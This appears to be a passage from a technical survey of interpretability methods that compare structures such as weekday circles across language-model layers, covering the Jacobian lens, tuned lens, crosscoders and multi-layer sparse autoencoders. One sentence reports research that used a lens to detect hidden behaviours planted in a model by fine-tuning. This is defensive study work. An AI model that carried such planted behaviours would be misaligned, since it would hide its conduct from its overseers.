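Gurnee and colleagues found a clear case of non-linear change in an experiment that didn't depend on a lens. They fed the model blends of two country names' embeddings in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country and then jumped to the other at a threshold. An affine map can't produce this change, because it keeps evenly spaced points on a line evenly spaced.

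An affine map could still match the two pure countries exactly. It may likewise translate weekday centroids well even if the later layer transforms the points between them differently.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It uses the model's derivatives and involves no training to match an output. If we nudge the activation h by a small amount δ, the final activation changes by roughly J δ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. J differs from one prompt and position to the next, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 passages of general text:

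J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where t is the position of the nudge and t′ is the same position or any later one. The lens is then

J-lens(h) = W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h),

and setting J(ℓ) to the identity gives the logit lens.

The derivative adds information about cause and effect. In the earlier example, a model computes an early ring x and a late ring y separately from the same embedding e, so a fitted map from x to y is exact. But changing x while holding e fixed does not change y, so the Jacobian of y with respect to x is zero, which correctly shows that there is no path from x to y.

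This is an estimate for small nudges, and moving Monday to Tuesday isn't small. Averaging can also hide an effect. If a nudge pushes the final state one way in half of contexts and the opposite way in the other half, the average is zero even though the later layers use the direction in every context.

The published method also needs some changes to compare two particular layers. The target can be layer 20 instead of the final layer, and the average can be taken over sentences that mention weekdays, since these are rare in general text. For a circle at the day's own token, it makes sense to count only effects at that position. Gurnee and colleagues tried a same-position version for ordinary readouts, and another in which the nudge couldn't change the attention patterns, and their results changed little. Even ten passages were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate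 concepts.

Multiplying the average Jacobians of successive layers doesn't generally give the average Jacobian across all of them. Suppose two successive layers each double a direction in the same half of contexts and erase it in the other half. The average effect of the pair is (4 + 0)/2 = 2, but each layer's own average is 1, so multiplying the averages gives 1. A map from layer 5 to layer 20 therefore has to come from derivatives taken across all the layers between them.

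### How the tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the question nor the answer. In one prompt, the intermediate concept was Mars and the answer was "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" in the lower ones. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% depth onwards.

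The researchers then assembled six sets of such prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the known intermediate concept. The J-lens did best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

| Lens | Map to the final layer | Source of the map | Agreement with the model's final prediction | Recovery of intermediate concepts |
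|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | assumes fixed coordinates | in between, at most depths | second |
| Tuned lens | A h + b | training to match the final prediction | best | worst |
| J-lens | J h | averaged derivatives | worst, at most depths | best |

These tests come from the paper that introduced the J-lens and were chosen to suit that lens's purpose. But the tuned lens's failure follows from its training. Early activations often contain enough information to guess what kind of word is coming, and the loss rewards the translator for making that guess. The template lens, another method in the same paper, identifies upcoming words from average activations and sometimes makes the same kind of early guess.

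On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

Skipping ahead to the final prediction is a serious problem when comparing structures across layers. All the translators in a model push their layers' activations towards that same prediction, so two translated layers can look alike even if the layers themselves have little in common. A fair test would apply the same translators to a structure known to be absent from one of the layers and check that the similarity disappears.

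The J-lens has its own bias towards what the model might say. Barez and colleagues list its focus on single tokens as a limitation. This matters little for weekday names that are single tokens, but more for a category whose name spans several. When Gurnee and colleagues approximated each concept's vector by a combination of 16 J-lens directions, the combination captured only 6–7% of the vector's variance but had most of the influence on what the model reported. The rest of the vector may contain a weekday circle that the model uses in other ways.

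### Where the averaged derivative breaks down

In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable, and the lens's directions for different tokens lie in a small subspace. Gurnee and colleagues compared these directions between layers with CKA and found three blocks: the first third, a long middle stretch and a few final layers. They sampled 25 layers, which makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. Since CKA ignores rotation, the similarity within the middle block shows that the tokens' directions keep their arrangement relative to one another, but not that each direction stays the same.

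Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the early noise may arise because the lens fails to read what early layers contain, or because those layers don't yet contain anything the model could put into words. Early layers do contain structure at least for weekdays, since Gupta and colleagues found the days in calendar order from layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The lens's failure to read a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer has no circle.

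Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse when the averaged Jacobian is a good readout. They treat the rest of the network as a function f that turns an activation h into the average of the final activations that follow. The best linear predictor of f(h) has the matrix

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

They use Stein's lemma to show that the averaged Jacobian exactly equals W* if the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Integrating by parts, the average slope of f equals minus the average of the product of f(h) and the gradient of log p(h), where p is the density of the activations. For a Gaussian with mean μ, that gradient is −Cov(h)⁻¹(h − μ), and substituting it gives W*.

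When inputs are not Gaussian, a function's average slope can differ from the slope of its best-fitting line. For example, let f(h) = h³, whose slope is 3h². If h follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the best-fitting line's slope are both 3. If h instead clusters tightly around −1 and +1, the average slope is still about 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1, because the line captures the change in f between the clusters rather than within each one.

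Weekday activations cluster in this way, around the corners of a heptagon. An average over weekday prompts would therefore mostly describe how later layers treat small variations within the Monday cluster, for example, which may differ from how they treat the step from Monday to Tuesday.

Yan and colleagues separate this error from a second one, which arises because no linear map can follow the curvature of f. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank as the starting layer approached the target layer. This supports the view that the J-lens itself is at least partly at fault in early layers. It also suggests that a Jacobian between layers 5 and 8 would be more reliable than one between layer 5 and the output.

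The averaged Jacobian can differ from W* without being wrong. The theorem requires Cov(h) to be invertible, and in the example with two rings computed from one embedding it isn't, because the early ring is an exact linear function of the embedding. The best predictor is therefore not unique in that example, but the derivative still gives the right causal answer.

Researchers have proposed several refinements to reduce the noise. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total size. When they kept only the largest 20% of pairs, the lens's top ten words included the intended concept at an average of 22.1 places across all layers and positions, up from 18.7. Keeping only the top 1% lowered the average to 16.5.

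The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each. It then combines the clusters with weights fitted so that known intermediate concepts appear in the lens's readout. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lens to look for hidden behaviours planted in a model by fine-tuning. When they decoded the change in the model's weights with it, it ranked words that reveal those behaviours higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. But the fitted cluster weights bring back some of the tuned lens's weakness, because the map depends partly on the readouts its designers wanted.

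When the researchers combined all layers, the ordinary J-lens rarely improved the ranking, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. Someone comparing layers could easily mistake this shared artefact for a persistent structure.

### Translators on images, tasks and weather

Translators have given mixed results outside ordinary next-token prediction. Krojer and colleagues tested them on language models that receive images as visual tokens, one for each patch. They trained a tuned lens on about 1.15 million of these tokens and had GPT-5 judge whether the lens's top words described the patch.

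| Lens | OLMo-7B with CLIP | Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 34.3% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Tuned lens | 25.2% | 7.4% | 6.4% | 8.9% |
| LatentLens | 72.3% | 74.3% | 77.4% | 62.3% |

Each column is a language model with its image encoder, and the figures are the share of visual tokens that GPT-5 judged interpretable, averaged over layers. LatentLens, the researchers' own method, finds the text activations closest to the visual token and returns the words they came from, without using a translator. Its high scores show that the visual tokens contained a lot of readable content that the tuned lens missed.

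A likely reason is that the model never learned to predict anything at the visual tokens. Its training loss covered only the caption words, so the tuned lens was trained to match final predictions that had little to do with the picture. The largest drops, of 31 to 44 percentage points, came at layers 24 to 31 of the OLMo model, even though the translators started as the identity and the weight penalty pulled them back towards it.

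A different training target has its own blind spot. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, an independent researcher's study of six models, used function vectors, directions that make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. In 14 combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked even though the logit lens couldn't read the right answer at any layer. Nadaf tested whether drifting coordinates were to blame by training translators of the form

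T(h) = (1 + δ) ⊙ h + b,

where ⊙ multiplies each coordinate by its own factor. The loss was the squared distance to the final activation. Thirteen of the 14 gaps remained.

This rules out a change of scale or offset, but not a rotation. A map that only rescales coordinates cannot move a circle from the first two axes to the third and fourth, because the circle has no component along those axes to rescale. In a follow-up, small non-linear networks recovered the answer in five of ten such cases, so some of the information was present in a form these translators couldn't recover.

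Nadaf also found that the translators removed a larger percentage of the squared error at later layers. The correlation between depth and improvement ranged from 0.61 to 0.91 across the models. Nadaf interprets this as the stream gradually rotating towards the output's coordinates. That interpretation is doubtful, because these translators can't rotate anything, and a stream approaching the output's coordinates should need less correction. Perhaps early activations lack so much of the final content that rescaling makes little difference, while at later layers more of the remaining error comes from scale and offset.

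Layers with larger corrections also tended to become less readable (a correlation of −0.48). Training a translator with squared error favors the content that varies most, which need not include the answer. Training with the KL loss instead favors content that affects the next token. Both losses can therefore neglect a small weekday circle, since it may have little variance and no effect on the next token.

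Weather models are a more favourable case. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) applied translators to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. These models encode the current weather as a grid of vectors, update the vectors through 16 to 48 blocks, and decode the result into a forecast. The researchers wanted to decode the state after each block, but the states accumulate an offset across blocks and may not share the decoder's coordinates. An affine translator for each block corrects both problems, so the remaining differences between decoded forecasts should reflect real changes in the forecast.

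In Aurora and ArchesWeather, the grid changes resolution partway through, so no single translator can map a state from before the change to the end of the model. Beylich and colleagues translated each state to the point just before the model's upsampling step, ran that step, and then applied another translator. This is safer than chaining translators by inverting one, because the model itself does the upsampling, which no affine map at a single location could reproduce.

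The decoded forecasts improved with each block. All three models settled large weather patterns early and refined smaller ones later. These results are easier to trust than next-token readouts because the decoder outputs wind, temperature and other quantities across the whole grid, and much more of the internal state affects the output. Each translator also applies the same matrix at every location, so it can't move a storm from one place to another.

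The translator can still do some local forecasting. If tomorrow's temperature at a location is partly a linear function of the early state there, the translator can learn that relationship and make the early blocks seem to have done more of the forecasting than they have. Beylich and colleagues found that the encoder and decoder contribute substantially to the forecast even when all the blocks between them are bypassed, but a trained translator placed between the two could account for part of that contribution.

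## Crosscoders: one dictionary trained on many layers

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced as an extension of the SAE, describes several layers at once with a single set of latents. It is trained to reconstruct the activations themselves, whereas a tuned lens translator handles one layer at a time and is trained to match the model's final prediction. Each crosscoder latent has one activation strength per token but a separate decoder direction for every layer, so a weekday circle could rotate between layers 5 and 20 while the latents that represent it stay the same.

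Let a(ℓ) be a token's activation at layer ℓ. The crosscoder combines all the layers into one code,

f = ReLU(Σ E(ℓ) a(ℓ) + b), summed over the layers,

where E(ℓ) is the encoder matrix for layer ℓ and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then rebuilds every layer from that code:

â(ℓ) = D(ℓ) f + c(ℓ).

Column i of D(ℓ), written dᵢ(ℓ), is the decoder vector of latent i at layer ℓ. Training minimises

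Σ ‖a(ℓ) − â(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(1)‖ + ... + ‖dᵢ(L)‖),

which is the total reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

The penalty sums a latent's decoder lengths across layers. A latent with lengths 3 and 4 in two layers adds 7 to the penalty per unit of activation, whereas it would add only 5 if the two vectors were treated as one long vector. Lindsey and colleagues prefer the sum for finding latents that belong to particular layers. With the long-vector penalty, a latent of length 3 in one layer could add a length of 0.1 in another and raise the penalty by only about 0.002, so few latents would have a length of exactly zero in any layer.

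The sum also means that one latent covering two layers incurs the same penalty as two latents covering one layer each, if their activations and lengths match. Sharing a latent still helps because it frees a dictionary entry for something else. The size of the dictionary may therefore partly determine whether a persistent circle gets one set of latents or two.

### Which layers a latent may read

The crosscoder above is acausal, because a latent can read late layers and help rebuild early ones. Other versions restrict the direction:

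| Version | Each latent reads | Each latent helps rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all the layers | the same layers |
| Weakly causal | the stream at one layer | the stream at that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | the stream at one layer | the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |

Usage of "causal" varies. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses it for any crosscoder that predicts later layers from earlier ones. In all these names, "causal" refers only to the order of the layers, because training fits every version to recorded activations and does not intervene on the model.

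The best-known strictly causal version is the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. It rebuilds the MLP output at layer ℓ as

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) f(1) + ... + D(ℓ→ℓ) f(ℓ),

where f(k) is the code that it reads from the stream at layer k. Each pair of layers needs its own decoder matrix, which makes the method expensive. Barez and colleagues report that training a set for Gemma-2-9B took about 3,844 hours of computing on H100 chips.

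A cross-layer transcoder represents persistence differently because it reconstructs what each MLP adds to the residual stream, rather than the stream itself. Suppose the MLP in layer 3 writes a weekday circle and later layers don't change it. A crosscoder trained on the stream has a decoder vector for the circle at every layer from 3 onwards. A cross-layer transcoder has one only at layer 3, although the circle is still in the stream afterwards. Strictly causal versions also miss whatever attention computes.

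### Eighteen layers in one dictionary

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They describe the work as preliminary.

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the separate SAEs. The layers therefore contain a lot of linearly correlated structure that separate SAEs have to store repeatedly. But the crosscoder also used more computation, because training one with F latents takes as much as training 18 SAEs with F latents each (18F latents in total). With equal computation, the SAEs had a lower loss, and in the largest runs the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to match them.

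The loss counts a latent once for every layer where it has a decoder vector. When each active latent is counted only once for the whole model, the crosscoder used far fewer active latents than per-layer SAEs at the same reconstruction error. Lindsey and colleagues note that grouping SAE latents that fire together might achieve the same result, but the randomness of SAE training makes this difficult.

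They also tried two designs that need less compute. In one, each latent covered a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed fairly evenly as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so no window size stood out. The other was a weakly causal crosscoder, which used compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal one but needed three to four times as many latents for the same performance. The acausal version may need fewer latents partly because it reads later layers.

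#### Where latents are strong

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the length of the decoder vector at each layer for 50 randomly chosen latents. For most latents, the length peaked at one layer and declined in the layers before and after it. The decline was sometimes sudden but often gradual, and many latents had decoder vectors of substantial length in most or all layers.

The shape of these curves depends on how the activations were rescaled. Before training, the researchers normalised each layer's activations so that all layers would count about equally. The residual stream grows with depth, so after normalisation the decoder vectors for a circle of constant radius shrink in later layers, even though no layer has removed anything. Multiplying each decoder vector by its layer's original scale undoes the shrinkage.

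A gradual rise is also ambiguous, because several layers may build a feature together, or one layer may produce it and the next amplify it. Lindsey and colleagues say that distinguishing these cases would take further work, ideally circuit analysis.

#### How directions change

Decoder directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent stayed strong. Some latents kept a fairly steady direction for as long as they were strong. Others changed direction about as fast as they faded, and at least one lasted through the whole model while changing direction rapidly.

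Beating chance is easy here, because random directions in such a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. A latent's direction could turn by 70° and still be far more stable than chance.

Lindsey and colleagues take the drift as a sign that residual connections don't simply pass these features along. This is probably true of many latents, but a latent's decoder vector at a given layer reflects everything in that layer that occurs with the latent. Its direction therefore also changes when a later layer adds new content and leaves the original feature intact.

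Barez and colleagues write that crosscoders suggest models keep some features across layers instead of recomputing them at each one. The 18-layer experiment can't show this, because a crosscoder identifies features by the inputs on which they fire. A feature that the model recomputes at layer 20 can fire on the same inputs as the original and share its latent.

A smaller experiment comes closer to separating old content from new. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder that read only the residual stream before one MLP and reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. The output-only latents seem to be newly computed. One responded to words for uniqueness in general, and its strongest inputs were latents for particular words, such as "special". Finding weekday latents in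 the output-only group would be good evidence that the MLP had built a new circle. Weekday latents present in both places would be harder to interpret, since the MLP might be strengthening the old circle or writing a copy elsewhere in the stream.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) measure drift between neighbouring layers indirectly in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. They multiplied the decoder vectors at one layer by the encoder at the next to estimate how strongly each latent's direction would activate every latent there if it passed through unchanged. In crosscoders, a latent's five strongest connections made up 33–39% of the total on average across eight models, compared with 20–24% for separate SAEs. We would expect concentrated connections if neighbouring layers used similar directions, but the figure doesn't show whether a latent connects most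 strongly to itself. Kaneko and colleagues warn that such measures overlap with the training objective of their proposed method, and they put more weight on interventions.

### Following a circle as a group of latents

A weekday circle involves several latents, so tracking it means tracking the group. A researcher could:

1. run the model on the weekday templates, average each latent's activation for each day, and select the latents whose averages differ most between days;
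2. put these averages in a table F, with one row per day, and rebuild the centroids at each layer from these latents alone, as F D(ℓ)ᵀ with the mean subtracted;
3. compare the planes that the rebuilt circles occupy at the two layers;
4. compare the distances between days within each circle.

Rebuilding the centroids is safer than comparing raw decoder vectors, whose lengths are partly arbitrary. Doubling a latent's activations and halving its decoder vectors changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty.

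For step 3, let the columns of Q₅ be two perpendicular unit vectors spanning the circle's plane at layer 5, and define Q₂₀ the same way for layer 20. The singular values of Q₅ᵀQ₂₀ are the cosines of the principal angles, which measure how far apart the planes are. Both angles are 0° if the planes are the same, and 90° if every vector in one plane is perpendicular to every vector in the other. Feucht and colleagues used the average of these cosines to compare the subspaces that Llama uses in different tasks, with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces as a baseline. For random planes in 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 0.02.

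Single decoder vectors can give the wrong answer because they include whatever the days have in common. Suppose that each day's decoder vector has a shared "weekday" part of length 2 and a part of length 1 that places it on the circle. The shared part stays fixed between the layers, and the circle changes in one of these ways:

| Change to the circle | Average cosine of single vectors | Principal angles | Distances between days |
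|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0°, 0° | same |
| every day moves one place round | 0.92 | 0°, 0° | same |
| the circle moves to a perpendicular plane | 0.80 | 90°, 90° | same |
| the days change order, in steps of two | 0.80 | 0°, 0° | different |

The circle has left its plane completely in one case and lost its calendar order in another, but an average cosine of 0.80 would look like modest drift.

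The selection should include every latent that separates some days from others, such as a "weekend" latent, which affects where Saturday and Sunday lie. The number of latents to expect is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama treats the weekdays as seven separate states, which would suit one latent per day. But *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* relied on many latents spread around the circle in its search of GPT-2.

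For a category simplex, step 4 is nearly useless, because unrelated decoder vectors of similar length also form a nearly regular simplex. Only comparing the subspaces that the decoder vectors span is informative.

No published study seems to have followed a weekday circle or a category simplex through a crosscoder in this way. The closest is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which found ten crosscoder latents that together trace a curve for the number of characters in a line, but compared their decoder vectors only at layer 2. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) compares groups of latents between all pairs of layers in Gemma 2 2B, but uses separate SAEs. It selects latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens and takes the median principal angle between the subspaces they span. These subspaces formed early, middle and late clusters,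 whereas groups of 100 randomly chosen rarer latents were close to 90° apart at every pair of layers. A similar baseline would suit the weekday latents.

### What the design assumes

Every layer of a crosscoder's reconstruction is a linear image of the same code. For a fixed set of active latents with independent decoder vectors at layer 5, the rebuilt layers satisfy

â(20) = D(20) D(5)⁺ (â(5) − c(5)) + c(20),

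where D(5)⁺ recovers the code from the layer. This linear relation holds whatever the model does between the layers. Finding it in the reconstructions is therefore no evidence that the model preserved anything linearly.

The assumption can hide a non-linear step. Suppose an early layer stores a quantity t, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a later layer stores only whether t exceeds one half. A single latent with activation t reconstructs the early layer perfectly and explains 75% of the variance in the later one. The latent would look like one feature that persists with some error, although the model has turned a continuous quantity into a binary one. The reconstruction error for the weekday prompts is therefore worth checking separately at each layer.

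The code can also be too flexible. With one latent for each day, D(5) can place the seven days in calendar order while D(20) places them in steps of two. The same latents fire on the same days in both layers, so their activations don't show that the order has changed. Only the comparison of distances in step 4 would reveal the change.

#### Reading from later layers

In an acausal crosscoder, a latent may fire because of a late layer alone. In Llama's weekday sums, for example, the circle for the answer appears reliably only in late layers. A latent for the answer "Monday" can fire based on layer 25. Because each latent has a single activation shared by all layers, its activity doesn't show that layer 10 held the answer.

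A non-zero decoder vector at layer 10 doesn't show that the model has computed the latent's feature by that layer. The decoder learns whatever layer 10 activations tend to occur when the latent is active. If the training text often asks for the day after Sunday, any trace of "Sunday" at layer 10 is correlated with a latent for the answer "Monday". A non-zero decoder vector for that latent can then improve the reconstruction of layer 10, even though the model hasn't worked out the answer yet.

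A weakly causal crosscoder avoids this problem. If a latent reads only layer 5 and distinguishes the days, then layer 5 contains information about the day. But the latent's decoder vectors at later layers still reflect only correlation, so the latent can reconstruct a late ring perfectly even if the model computed that ring separately from the token embedding. Without an intervention, no version of the crosscoder can distinguish a structure that the model rebuilt from one that persisted or rotated. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which uses crosscoders to compare stages of a model's training, combines decoder lengths with an intervention, setting a latent to zero and measuring the effect on the model's answers.

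### Where latents get their information

It seems normal for latents in acausal crosscoders to rely on one or two layers. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) trained crosscoders on eight consecutive middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents, about 64 of them active per token. The training kept only the largest activations in each batch instead of penalizing decoder length.

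They measured how widely each latent spread over the layers in two ways. Norm coherence uses the lengths of the decoder vectors:

norm coherence = (sum of the lengths over the layers) / (largest length).

It is 1 if one layer has all the length and 8 if all eight layers have equal lengths. Functional coherence replaces the lengths with a measure of where the latent gets its information. For each layer, the researchers set that layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input, left the other seven alone, and recorded how much the latent's activation changed:

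S(ℓ) = average of |z − z without layer ℓ| / z,

where z is the latent's normal activation. Functional coherence is the sum of the eight values of S divided by the largest. For example, if removing one layer changes a latent by 70% and removing any of the others changes it by 10%, its functional coherence is 1.4/0.7 = 2.

In Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, but the average functional coherence was about 2. Most latents helped reconstruct all eight layers but depended mainly on one or two. Decoder norms, which Lindsey and colleagues plotted, therefore can't show which layers a latent depends on.

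Low functional coherence shows that a crosscoder latent's encoder depends on few layers, but the feature itself may be present in all of them. If a weekday circle persists unchanged through all eight layers, reading any one of them is enough, and a latent that reads just one has a functional coherence of only 1. Demou and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features.

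The same point applies to the paper's examples. In a modified crosscoder on Gemma, latents for digits and closing brackets had a functional coherence of 1.0, while one for US states and cities scored 6.9. Demou and colleagues treat the first kind as shallow, layer-bound patterns. But the identity of a digit is probably easy to read at many layers, which would also explain why one layer suffices.

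#### Two proposed causes and a remedy

Demou and colleagues blame two properties of the standard design. A latent's weights at different layers are separate parameters, so its directions at layers 9 and 10 can be unrelated. The training loss also doesn't penalize a latent for relying on a single layer.

They address the separate weights with a tensor factorisation. In the main version, a small matrix represents each coordinate of the stream, each latent and each layer, and an encoder weight is the trace of a product of three of them:

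E(coordinate j, latent i, layer ℓ) = tr(Aⱼ Bᵢ C_ℓ).

The decoder has the same form. Because all the latents share the A and C matrices, an update that helps one latent at one layer also changes the weights of other latents.

Random masking is meant to reduce the reliance on single layers. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero for any given token, so about a third of tokens lose at least one of the eight layers. The crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight. A latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is missing, so training pushes it to read others as well.

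At the sizes used in the main experiments, the factorisation does little to restrict individual latents. In Pythia-410M, the matrix Bᵢ has 302 × 27 = 8,154 entries, nearly as many as the 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 encoder weights of an ordinary latent. Sharing factors probably helps more by changing the course of training than by ruling out solutions.

#### Results on four models

To test whether the latents were useful, the researchers evaluated each dictionary on six classification tasks, including profession, news topic, language and product-review sentiment. For each task, they chose the single latent that best separated the classes and measured its F1 score on new examples. F1 combines the share of the latent's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. The table shows the average F1 in per cent, with the mean squared reconstruction error in brackets.

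| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 (0.53) | 67.6 (0.64) | 78.3 (0.32) | 73.5 (0.33) |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 (0.03) | 47.4 (0.05) | 74.3 (0.03) | 68.1 (0.03) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 (0.22) | 47.0 (0.31) | 78.4 (0.22) | 71.2 (0.23) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 (1.58) | 51.2 (3.29) | 81.9 (2.03) | 73.0 (2.07) |

The standard crosscoder had the largest reconstruction error on every model and scored well below the SAE on three of the four tests. Factorisation reduced the error and raised the scores in every case, although the SAE still reconstructed Gemma's activations more accurately. A simpler factorisation gave broadly similar results.

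Activations for the different classes were also further apart in the factorised versions, by one to three orders of magnitude. That comparison is less reliable than F1 because the researchers didn't fix the length of the decoder vectors. A dictionary could therefore double this distance by doubling all its activations and halving its decoder vectors.

GPT-4o-mini classified each latent as representing either a meaningful concept or a surface pattern such as punctuation. It labelled 128 to 405 latents as meaningful in the standard crosscoders and 1,195 to 3,319 in the factorised and masked ones. Surface-pattern latents were also more common in the factorised and masked crosscoders on every model except Gemma.

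### Finding cross-layer features or encouraging them

Functional coherence stayed at about 2 with factorisation alone, and adding masking roughly doubled it. Demou and colleagues present this increase as the recovery of features that standard crosscoders miss, but there are good reasons to think the training encourages the increase.

All these experiments use the same language model. If identical activations give an average coherence of 2 or 4 depending on how the crosscoder learned to encode them, the number mainly describes the crosscoder. Some increase was to be expected, because masking trains the latents to withstand the removal of one layer, which is the operation the metric uses. But masking a standard crosscoder without factorisation did not produce the increase.

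Higher coherence also didn't make the latents better at classification. On every model, F1 was highest without masking. In further tests on Pythia-410M, coherence rose steadily as the masking probability went from 0 to 10%, while F1 fell by up to 14 points. We can't tell from the GPT-4o-mini comparison which change produced the more meaningful latents, because the standard crosscoder was compared only with the version that had both changes.

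Masking can't add information, however, so if only layer 12 contained a feature, no latent could detect it with layer 12 removed. If a latent still detects its feature when any single layer is removed, the feature can be read from more than one layer. This is useful evidence about where a feature is available, and a standard crosscoder doesn't provide it. But it shows only that the feature is redundant across layers, which can happen either because layers pass it on or because they compute it again.

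To test how much of the coherence comes from the training itself, one could train the same crosscoder on activations taken from a different, unrelated text at each layer, so that no feature spans the layers. If coherence still rose with masking, the metric would be unreliable.

Demou and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only eight middle layers, one dictionary size and one way of enforcing sparsity. They give no rule for choosing the masking probability and factor sizes in advance, and the best values seem to vary between models and datasets. They also caution that an inexpensive judge like GPT-4o-mini doesn't always distinguish meaning from grammar. The main results come from one training run per version and model, so the effect of a different random seed on the latents and their coherence is unknown.

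## Dictionaries tied across layers or matched afterwards

A crosscoder gives each latent one activation strength per token and lets its direction differ between layers. Some researchers have instead tried a single dictionary in which each latent keeps one direction but its strength can differ between layers. Others train an ordinary SAE at each layer and look for corresponding latents afterwards.

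### One dictionary for every layer

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) trains a single SAE on residual stream activations from all layers. Each layer's activation is a separate training example, so 1,000 tokens give 12,000 examples in a 12-layer model. The SAE keeps the 32 strongest latents for each example and sets the rest to zero. If a weekday circle stayed in the same plane from layer 5 to layer 20, the same latents should represent it throughout.

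The researchers first tried a design closer to a crosscoder, which joined all the layers' activations into one vector. They dropped it because a single code for all layers can't show in which layers a latent is active. With the new design, they studied five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-2 small. On the three smallest Pythia models, the multi-layer SAE reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained on single layers.

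They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they turned each latent's activations on a token into a distribution over layers:

P(layer ℓ | token t, latent j) = activation of j at ℓ / sum of its activations over all layers.

The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at one layer, and it grows as the activity spreads out. Lawson and colleagues report two ratios:

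- Over many tokens, the average latent's variance was 54–88% of the total variance over all latents. Knowing which latent is active therefore reveals fairly little about the layer.
- On a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of the same latent's variance over many tokens.

So a latent might be active around layer 3 for one token and around layer 9 for another, but it seldom stays active in between. Lawson and colleagues describe most activity on a single prompt as isolated to one layer, though the ratios allow slightly more spread. If activity is spread evenly over 12 layers, the total variance is 11.9, and ratios of 70% and 5% then give a variance of 0.42 on one token. Equal activity at two neighbouring layers would give 0.25, and at three layers 0.67. A typical latent could therefore stay active for two or three layers, but not for ten.

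The result over many tokens also depends on the measure. In larger dictionaries the variance ratio rose, but latents were active at fewer layers. Variance depends on how far apart the layers are, so a latent active at layers 0 and 5 has a variance of 6.25, compared with 0.67 for one active at layers 2, 3 and 4.

Drift could explain why latents switch off so soon. In Oskin's small models, concepts rotated by about 29° per layer. If they kept rotating in the same plane, a latent with a fixed direction would keep 87% of its signal after one layer, 53% after two and 5% after three. But a latent can also switch off when its feature hasn't moved, because newer content can push the weekday latents out of the top 32 as the stream grows. Lawson and colleagues mention both drift and larger updates as possible obstacles. Finding the same weekday latents at two layers is therefore good evidence that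 the directions match, but finding different ones doesn't show that the circle rotated.

The SAE might also have learned a separate copy of a latent for each range of layers. Lawson and colleagues looked for pairs of latents with similar decoder vectors and found few. For comparison, they made noisy copies of random vectors, which had cosines of about 0.5 with one another. The check would therefore have detected copies up to about 60° apart, but not copies of a feature that had rotated further between layers.

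Kaneko and colleagues tried a looser form of tying, with one encoder for all layers and a separate decoder for each. On three GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M, a latent's five strongest connections to the next layer made up 17–21% of the total, slightly less than the 20–23% for separate SAEs. They suggest that the best encoder differs between layers, so a shared one has to be a compromise.

### Translating the layers first

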